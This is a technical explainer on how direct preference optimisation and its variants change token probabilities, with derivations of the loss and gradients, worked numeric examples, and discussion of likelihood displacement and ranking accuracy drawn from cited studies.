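# How Direct Preference Optimisation and Its Variants Change Token Probabilities

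## How a language model is trained on chosen and rejected responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another AI model has judged the chosen response to be the better of the two. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. DPO is still a regular stage in training open models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what late training changes inside models, lists DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

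### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation in two steps. A neural network first turns the text into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token's logit is then the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's own vector, the token unembedding.

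The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because of the division, the probabilities always add up to one. A token can therefore lose probability when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit doesn't change.

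To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view. Take the response "A warm coat" to a question about what to wear, and treat it as three tokens. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.5, then "warm" 0.25, then "coat" 0.8, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Products of hundreds of such numbers become unmanageably small, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

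log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y₁ to y₃ its tokens, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives y after x. In the example the sum is −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.22 = −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that DPO includes every token in each response's sum, with no masking. A response of ordinary length therefore has a log-probability tens or hundreds below zero. Even a drop of 10 in log-probability makes a response about 22,000 times less likely.

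### Supervised fine-tuning and the gradient step

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a high probability. For each prompt x and response y, training reduces the loss −log π(y | x).

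Training reduces a loss through many small gradient steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each of the model's parameters, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this for DPO as

Δθ = −η ∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. All responses to all prompts share the same parameters. A step that one example calls for will therefore shift the probabilities of many responses that the example does not contain.

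SFT gives the model responses to imitate but none to avoid. It also depends on someone writing good answers, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it is often easier for people to compare two answers than for experts to write one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies and a label for the one that a human preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), reports that most of the popular datasets now use a strong language model as the judge.

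To learn from such labels, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which is closely related to the rating system used in chess. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, here called a reward and written r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the difference between the scores:

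P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward that is higher by 1 gives 0.73, and one that is higher by 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Real preferences do not always fit this assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two common violations: people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators want different things. DPO still inherits the assumption, and its loss also depends only on differences between rewards, not on their absolute level.

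### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses the preference pairs indirectly. After SFT, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the recorded preferences probable under Bradley–Terry. They then use the language model to generate responses to a set of prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. They usually make this adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing responses.

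Without a constraint, this procedure would push the model towards responses that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the trained model generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between its own probability for the response and the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and that without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

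According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF must hold four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference model and β for a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise the average, over prompts and over responses drawn from π, of

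r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

This penalised objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO. The best possible policy, π\*, takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns maximising into minimising and gives the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, π\* is the optimal policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by β, the optimal policy makes it e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. With a smaller β, the same rewards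 move the optimal policy further from the reference model.

Nobody can compute Z(x) directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of length 100. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

so that a policy and its reference model together determine the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone.

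In the last step the troublesome term drops out. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. Substituting the trained model π for the unknown π\*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the recorded preference has under the model, one arrives at the DPO loss for a single pair:

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

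The quantity β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The formula no longer contains a reward model, and evaluating it doesn't require the model to generate new text.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF applies only to the optimal policy. DPO has no separate term that measures drift from the reference model during training, and Raheja and Pochhi observe that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model before then. The training data also do not determine that optimum. If they fixed the reward difference between every two responses to a prompt, they would determine each response's probability, because probabilities must add up to one. A typical dataset fixes only one of these differences per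 prompt, out of an astronomical number.

The method worked well in its first tests. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Later comparisons have mostly favoured reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that it tends to perform slightly better, and that developers keep using DPO because it is simple and because the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

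### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The loss does not specify where the two responses come from. For on-policy data, the model to be trained generates the responses and a judge ranks them. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as other models or a public dataset. The source affects how probable the responses are before training begins.

Developers get chosen and rejected responses from different sources. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which covers two models from IBM's Granite family, the final stage is one pass of DPO over about 1,000 on-policy pairs, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, mixed responses from their own model into a larger pool. For Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of another model, Qwen 3, and the rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter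 version. Lambert explains the reasoning behind this choice, which is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. He thinks best practice is still evolving.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that standard DPO generates no new responses during fine-tuning. So even if the pairs are on-policy at the start, after the first updates the model is learning from responses by an earlier version of itself. Online versions of DPO avoid this by sampling and judging new pairs throughout training.

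DPO has many variants, together known as direct alignment methods. The main ones in this report are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), simple preference optimisation (SimPO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and DPO-Positive. They differ in the shape of the loss, the kind of labels, whether they use a reference model, or whether they put extra weight on the chosen response.

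### A loss that depends only on the margin

Rearranging the terms inside σ makes plain what DPO asks of a model. They equal β times the difference between two margins:

[ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ] − [ log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

The second bracket is a constant, since the reference model never changes. Only the first can move, and it contains the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their level. Suppose that both responses start at −100 under the reference model and that β is 0.1:

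| Log-probability of chosen response | Log-probability of rejected response | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (start) | −100 (start) | 0 | 0.69 |
| −90 | −110 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −100 | −120 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −110 | −130 | 20 | 0.13 |

The last three rows count as the same amount of progress, but in the bottom row the response the judge preferred has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was before training.

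Such cases are common enough that Razin and colleagues named them likelihood displacement. Sasaki and Sato (2026) recorded a clear example in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, when they trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability fell from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected responses and from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen ones. The margin between them grew throughout, from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes over so few pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen to −280.5 by the hundredth.

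## The DPO gradient, from the pair to the single token

The loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it leaves open how each of them moves. That movement depends on the gradient step, which we can write exactly, first for whole responses and then for the logits of each token.

### The gradient of one pair

The DPO loss for one pair is L = −log σ(m), where the margin m is r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) and r̂(x, y) is the implicit reward of a response. By the chain rule, the gradient of L with respect to the parameters is dL/dm times the gradient of m.

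The sigmoid has the derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so −log σ(m) has the slope −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model's terms in m are constants, so the gradient of m is β(∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)). Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −βc ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ), with c = σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) )

Readers can check this against the main text of the original paper, but not its appendix, where Rafailov and colleagues mistakenly swap the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid. That swap would make c grow as training succeeds.

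A gradient step against ∇L changes the parameters by ηβc times the bracket. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen response would move them along ∇log π(y⁺ | x). So a DPO step is an SFT step on the chosen response plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both scaled by the same factor. For a single pair, the reference model affects only the size of the step, through c.

### The weight c

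At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and c = σ(0) = 1/2 for every pair. c shrinks as the gap between the pair's two log-probabilities widens. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.12 once the gap has widened by 20, and to 0.007 once it has widened by 50. If training on other pairs narrows the gap by 20 instead, c rises to 0.88, still below its upper limit of 1.

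Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(m) is the probability of the recorded preference given the implicit rewards, and c is 1 − σ(m). Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, generalise this to data in which one response appears in several comparisons. The push on a response is proportional to its win rate in the data minus the win rate predicted from the implicit rewards. With a single comparison, the preferred response has a win rate of 1, so the difference is 1 − σ(m), or c.

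The weight measures progress relative to the reference model, so it can be small even when the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training moves them to −115 and −105. The gap has narrowed by 10, so c has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27, but the rejected response's log-probability is still 10 higher.

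Wrong labels are another weak point. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a reasonably good model will tend to do worse than the reference on a mislabelled pair, since the rest of the data pull it the other way. The pair's c therefore climbs towards 1, and the pair gets larger steps than correctly labelled ones, because the formula does not distinguish wrong pairs from hard ones.

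However, the method fails if the weight does not shrink. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x) while in effect holding c constant. When summarising forum posts, the resulting model wrote a few sensible words and then repeated "when" until the end of the output. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected responses' likelihood. The formula supports their explanation, because a log-probability has no lower bound and a constant c keeps pushing it down indefinitely. In DPO, c falls roughly as e⁻ᵐ once the margin m is large, so the downward push weakens.

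DPO's push on the margin weakens as the margin grows but never stops, because c is positive at every finite margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, link this unlimited growth to false answers given at a probability of 0.95 or more. They cap the margin at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. Over several passes through the data with Mistral-7B, the cap reduced these confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. This result is consistent with the formula, but it doesn't show how much harm the growth does in the single pass that many developers use.

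### From responses to logits

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum as well:

∇log π(y | x) = ∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + ∇log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

In the gradient step, every term for the chosen response is multiplied by +βc, and every term for the rejected response by −βc. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, all tokens of both responses share the factor βc, apart from its sign, while prompt tokens contribute no terms. A response of 500 tokens therefore contributes five times as many terms as one of 100. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) addresses this imbalance by sampling the same number of tokens from each response. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead gives each token its own weight.

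To see what a single term does, take one position in a response. Let zⱼ be the logit of token j there and pⱼ its probability. If the response has token k at this position, the softmax gives

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of this in zₖ is 1 − pₖ, and its slope in any other logit zⱼ is −pⱼ. The gradient over the whole vocabulary is therefore the one-hot vector of token k, which has a 1 at k and 0 everywhere else, minus the model's distribution, and its entries always sum to zero. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient for the second token is (−0.67, +0.76, −0.09).

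For the chosen response, the step adds this vector, scaled by ηβc, to the logits. The logit of the token in the text goes up, and the logit of every other token goes down in proportion to that token's probability. For the rejected response, the signs are reversed.

A token that already has a probability near 1 therefore receives almost no gradient. At a probability of 0.99, its own logit gets a push of 0.01, and all the other logits together get −0.01. At 0.05, its own logit gets 0.95. Likewise, a token in the rejected response with a probability near 1 is pushed down only weakly.

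Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same distinction between coefficients and gradients. DPO multiplies each token's gradient by the same coefficient, but the gradients differ greatly in size. In the Helpful and Harmless dataset, 69 frequent token types, largely common words, punctuation and formatting marks, account for 55.1% of all response tokens. These tokens reveal little about which response people preferred. When the researchers kept only these tokens and had a reward model rank the results, it agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance, compared with 67.8% for complete responses. The 55.1% figure is a share of tokens and not of the update, since many of these tokens are easy to predict in context and therefore have small gradients.

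The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit stays bounded even when the token's probability p is low. As the logit rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), and dividing by p leaves 1 − p, which is never more than 1. Houliston and colleagues write ∇log π as ∇π / π and observe that a low probability in the denominator enlarges the update, but with respect to the logit, ∇π contains a factor of p that cancels the denominator. *3D-Properties* (2024) finds that, with respect to the probabilities of whole responses, the rejected gradient becomes extremely large and the chosen one very small. Training doesn't adjust those probabilities directly, however, and *3D-Properties* concludes that the two gradients are of the same scale with respect to the logits.

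The worry is still partly justified, because as a rejected token becomes less likely, the gradient on its logit approaches its full size and stays there, and only c can reduce it. A later section covers how such a negative gradient affects the remaining tokens when it acts alone.

### Before, at and after the first difference

Some terms of the two responses cancel when they are added together. For example, the chosen response might be "A warm coat" and the rejected one "A light coat".

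Both responses begin with "A" after the same prompt, so the term log π("A" | x) appears in both sums with opposite signs and cancels. Because it cancels exactly in the margin, before differentiation, it contributes no gradient to the logits or to any parameter in the network. The same is true of a shared prefix of any length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that every response token receives a gradient, which is right for each response taken separately but wrong for the shared prefix of a pair.

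At the second position the tokens differ but the context is still the same, so the model has one distribution p for both. The chosen term contributes the one-hot vector of "warm" minus p. The rejected term, with its sign reversed, contributes p minus the one-hot vector of "light". The two copies of p cancel:

(one-hot of "warm" − p) − (one-hot of "light" − p) = one-hot of "warm" − one-hot of "light"

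Only two logits receive a push at this position, +1 for "warm" and −1 for "light", whatever the probabilities of the two tokens. If "warm" already had a probability of 0.99, the chosen term would push its logit up by only 0.01, but the rejected term would add the other 0.99. The rule that near-certain tokens get almost no gradient applies to each response's term, but not to the difference between the two terms at this position.

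From the third position on, the contexts differ. The word "coat" follows "A warm" in the chosen response and "A light" in the rejected one, and the model computes a separate distribution for each context. Suppose it gives "coat" 0.8 and "jacket" 0.2 after "A warm", and "coat" 0.4 and "jacket" 0.6 after "A light". The push on the logits of "coat" and "jacket" is then (+0.2, −0.2) after "A warm" and (−0.6, +0.6) after "A light".

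The outcome depends on how much a change in one context carries over to the other. With no carry-over, the log-probability of "coat" after "A warm" rises at a rate of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With full carry-over, the pushes add up to (−0.4, +0.4), and "coat" becomes less likely after "A warm" too, with its log-probability falling at a rate of 0.16. The judge's preference and the loss are the same in both cases.

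*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the case with full carry-over, for two responses that differ in a single token. The proof assumes that, at each position after the difference, the model gives the actual token at least as high a probability in the chosen context as in the rejected one, and gives each alternative token no higher a probability. The probabilities of the chosen response's tokens then stay the same before the difference, rise at it, and fall after it. The assumption is strong because a model could give the ending a lower probability in the better response.

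They also measured the similarity of single-token gradients in GPT-2 small, trained on pairs of the form "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions. Those of the identical tokens were much more alike, in some cases with a cosine similarity close to 1. So in this small model, an update to a token in one context also has a considerable effect on the same token in a similar context. The inner product of the two responses' gradients gives the net effect, which the section on gradient entanglement covers.

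Two independently sampled responses usually diverge within a few tokens, and their contexts differ at every later position. Exact cancellation therefore covers only a small part of the pair. It covers much more when someone makes the rejected response by editing the chosen one, or when two solutions to a mathematical problem share their opening steps.

### An example with four tokens

The first differing position is simple enough to work out in full. Let the vocabulary have four tokens with the probabilities A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.08 and D 0.02, and let training adjust their logits directly. If the logits change by small amounts Δz, the log-probability of token k changes by

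Δ log pₖ = Δzₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ

that is, by the change in its own logit minus the average change, in which each token counts by its probability.

Suppose the judge prefers B over A. Per unit step, B's logit rises by 1 and A's falls by 1, so the average change is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Subtracting it gives +1.3 for B, −0.7 for A and +0.3 for both C and D. If the judge prefers A over D instead, the average is 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. A then gains 0.42, D loses 1.58, and B and C lose 0.58 each. To find how much probability each token gains or loses, multiply its change in log-probability by its probability:

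| Token | Probability | B over A: change in log-probability | B over A: change in probability | A over D: change in log-probability | A over D: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.70 | −0.420 | +0.42 | +0.252 |
| B | 0.30 | +1.30 | +0.390 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| C | 0.08 | +0.30 | +0.024 | −0.58 | −0.046 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.30 | +0.006 | −1.58 | −0.032 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0 | | 0 |

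The changes in probability sum to zero, as they must.

C and D both become more likely, even though neither is in the first pair. The change for any token outside the pair is p(rejected) − p(chosen), so these tokens gain probability when the rejected token is more probable than the chosen one and lose it when the rejected token is less probable. In the second pair, B loses more than five times as much probability as D, the rejected token. D's probability was only 0.02, so most of A's gain has to come from B.

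For the chosen token, the change is 1 + p(rejected) − p(chosen). Yuan and colleagues derive this in their appendix, but the equation in their main text has the two probabilities swapped. The expression can't be negative, so a small step on the pair never makes the chosen token less likely at the first differing token, provided training can adjust the logits directly.

These figures are rates for small steps, and an actual step multiplies them by ηβc, which is very small. With a push of 0.1 on each of the two logits in the first pair, an exact calculation gives +0.126 for B, −0.074 for A and +0.026 for C and D, close to a tenth of the rates in the table. With a push of 1, C and D end up about 12% less likely than before, although their initial rate was positive, because they start to lose probability once B becomes more likely than A.

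### What the example leaves out

The four logits in the example belong to one context, and training changes only those logits. If a real model had a separate list of logits for every context, a small step on a pair could not lower the probability of that pair's chosen response. The probabilities of tokens in the shared prefix would not change, and the probability of each later token in the chosen response would stay the same or rise. Any fall after a small step must therefore come from parameters that several contexts share.

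The last layer of a network shows how a training step in one context affects others. It computes each token's logit as the inner product of the context's hidden embedding h and the token's unembedding. In the setting that Yuan and colleagues analyse, only the unembeddings are trainable, and the gradient for a token's unembedding is its logit gradient multiplied by h. When the judge prefers B over A, B's unembedding moves along h and A's moves the opposite way. Because all contexts use the same unembeddings, B's logit also rises in another context with hidden embedding h′, in proportion to the inner product of h and h′. The effect is larger when the model represents the two contexts more similarly. When the deeper layers are trained too, their changes add further side effects.

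A token's probability can therefore still change when its own gradient term is zero. Saini and colleagues point this out for the frequent tokens that their method removes from the loss. The same is true of tokens in the shared prefix, where the cancellation removes only their own terms.

The optimiser is a smaller complication. Rafailov and colleagues trained on batches of 64 pairs with RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the actual step is not exactly parallel to the gradient. This division also largely cancels a constant factor such as the β in front of the formula, but c still determines how much each pair counts relative to the others in its batch.

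Kim and colleagues observed the effect of sharing in single training steps. After one step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while most other responses barely changed in probability. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. The researchers then took one step on a whole dataset of pairs. The loss on each pair pushed the probability of its chosen response up, but after the joint step many chosen responses had become less likely.

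## Likelihood displacement: when the chosen response becomes less likely

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training. Suppose that training has reduced the preference loss on a dataset. Displacement has occurred if the chosen responses now have a lower average log-probability than at the start:

average of log π(y⁺ | x) after training < average of log π(y⁺ | x) before training

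The same test applies to a single pair, without the average, but the result can differ from the dataset's. If one chosen response gains 5 in log-probability and another loses 20, the dataset shows displacement but the first pair does not. The definition leaves out the rejected response, but under DPO the loss on a pair falls only if the margin grows, so in a displaced pair the rejected response has lost even more log-probability.

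Because probabilities add up to one, other responses gain whatever probability the chosen response loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, for example because they have the same meaning, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The log-probability of the chosen response falls in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A 200-token response is one of a vast number of possible wordings, and a model may stop producing that wording while still giving the same answer.

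Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign in instruction following, since DPO has improved many models at it. They worry more about mathematics, because several groups had found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Only a few responses to such problems are correct, so they argue that almost any displacement should be catastrophic. That argument is stronger for final answers than for whole solutions, because there are many ways to word a correct solution.

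### Displacement and wrong rankings

DPO can also leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied this failure through ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy compares two responses under one model, whereas displacement compares one response under two models, before and after training. Either failure can occur without the other, as these invented log-probabilities show:

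| Before training (chosen, rejected) | After training (chosen, rejected) | Displacement? | Ranking after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100, −120 | −110, −150 | yes | correct |
| −120, −100 | −115, −105 | no | wrong |
| −120, −100 | −125, −115 | yes | wrong |

The margin grows in all three rows, so DPO's loss falls in all of them.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

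They also proved how far the loss must fall before a ranking changes. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability d higher than the chosen response's, the ranking becomes correct exactly when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βd). With β = 0.1 and a gap of 20, the loss has to drop from 0.69 to 0.13. With a gap of 50, it has to drop to 0.007, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is almost zero.

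Ranking accuracy depends partly on length, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and chosen responses are usually longer. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, ranked 42% of the AlpacaFarm validation pairs correctly, and 54% after length normalisation. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a test of model quality.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response lost probability but often stayed more probable than the rejected one, so the ranking was still correct.

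### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement by training models on one prompt with one pair of single-token responses, such as "No" preferred over "Never". The prompts came from the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model answers whether it would say such a thing. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained each with 100 steps of DPO. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

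The chosen token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 in probability. These figures are the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. They are not the difference between the start and the end, which is what the definition of displacement compares. The appendix lists the three tokens that had gained most by certain steps, and from this one can partly recover the net change:

| Model | Preference | Largest fall during training | Net change of chosen token after 100 steps |
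|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.69 (0.96 to 0.27) | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.84 (0.85 to 0.01) | among the top three gainers in only 1 of 8 runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.22 (0.99 to 0.77) | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.21 (0.65 to 0.44) | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.96 (0.99 to 0.03) | not among the top three gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.59 (0.98 to 0.39) | +0.86 |

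In four of the six cases, the chosen token's probability rose steeply in the first few steps and later lost part of that gain, but ended well above its starting value. These four cases do not meet the definition of displacement over the full run, although they would if the change were measured from the peak.

The best-known result is that training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight runs that counted. This gain did not last. By step 25, the token "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100 two spaced versions of "no" shared most of the probability. The larger models showed weaker signs of the same reversal. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top gainers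 at step five in only one of five runs. A model can therefore move towards the opposite of the chosen answer before it reaches a harmless end state, so the outcome depends on when training stops.

Other researchers had attributed displacement to models with too little capacity, to interference between many training examples or many tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. The experiment shows that displacement can occur without any of these. A model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity for one example with one-token answers, and when Razin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the chosen token's probability still fell by between 0.10 and 0.99 at some point in training. Any of the three could still make displacement worse, and training on many examples has been shown to do so.

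### How the chosen token can fall in a single context

In the four-token example, training adjusted each logit separately, and a small step could never lower the chosen token's probability. In a network, all the logits for one context depend on the same hidden embedding h, so changing h changes all of them. The chosen token's probability can therefore fall even without interference between different contexts.

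Suppose that training can change only h. Write u⁺ and u⁻ for the unembeddings of the chosen and the rejected token. The logit gap between them is the inner product of h with u⁺ − u⁻, so a DPO step moves h in the direction u⁺ − u⁻. Now take three tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings: (1, 0) for the chosen token, (2, 1) for the rejected one and (−1, 0) for a third that points exactly away from the chosen one. The direction of the step is (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). The inner product of this direction with each unembedding gives the change in that token's logit. The average logit change, weighted by probability, is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.4, and subtracting it gives the change in log-probability:

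| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Rejected | (2, 1) | 0.1 | −3 | −2.6 | −0.26 |
| Other | (−1, 0) | 0.4 | +1 | +1.4 | +0.56 |

The margin grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but the chosen token becomes less likely, and the token opposite it gains all the probability that the other two lose. This happens because the rejected token lies further along the chosen token's direction than the chosen token does. Moving h backwards along that direction therefore lowers both logits, but lowers the rejected one faster.

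Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a large inner product between u⁺ and u⁻ pushes the chosen token's probability down, as do probable third tokens whose unembeddings align with u⁺ − u⁻. The same alignment determines which third tokens gain most. Unembeddings partly encode meaning as directions, so if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, subtraction removes much of what they share. Subtracting "Never" from "No" may largely cancel the negative sense, and what is left need not favour negative answers. For every pair Razin and colleagues tested, the part of u⁺ − u⁻ at right angles to u⁺ was longer than the part along u⁺.

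Real training also changes the unembeddings, which tends to raise the chosen token's probability. This adds (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) · ‖h‖² to the chosen token's change, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens and ‖h‖ is the length of h. This amount is never negative, so if only the unembeddings can change, training on a single prompt cannot lower the chosen token's probability, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

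In the example, the three probabilities imply that h is about (0.11, −1.72), so the added amount is 0.6 × 2.97 = 1.78. With both parts trainable, the chosen token would rise at a rate of 1.18 instead of falling at 0.6. Doubling all the unembeddings and halving h would leave every probability unchanged, but the two contributions would become −2.4 and +0.45, and the chosen token would fall. So displacement depends on the size of the unembeddings relative to h, as well as on the angles between the vectors.

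### The CHES score for longer responses

With longer responses, contexts also affect one another through their shared unembeddings. Razin and colleagues show that every position in the rejected response affects every position in the chosen one. The effect is the inner product of the two positions' hidden embeddings, multiplied by the inner product of their logit gradients, which lies between −2 and 2. Positions within the chosen response affect one another in the same way but with the opposite sign.

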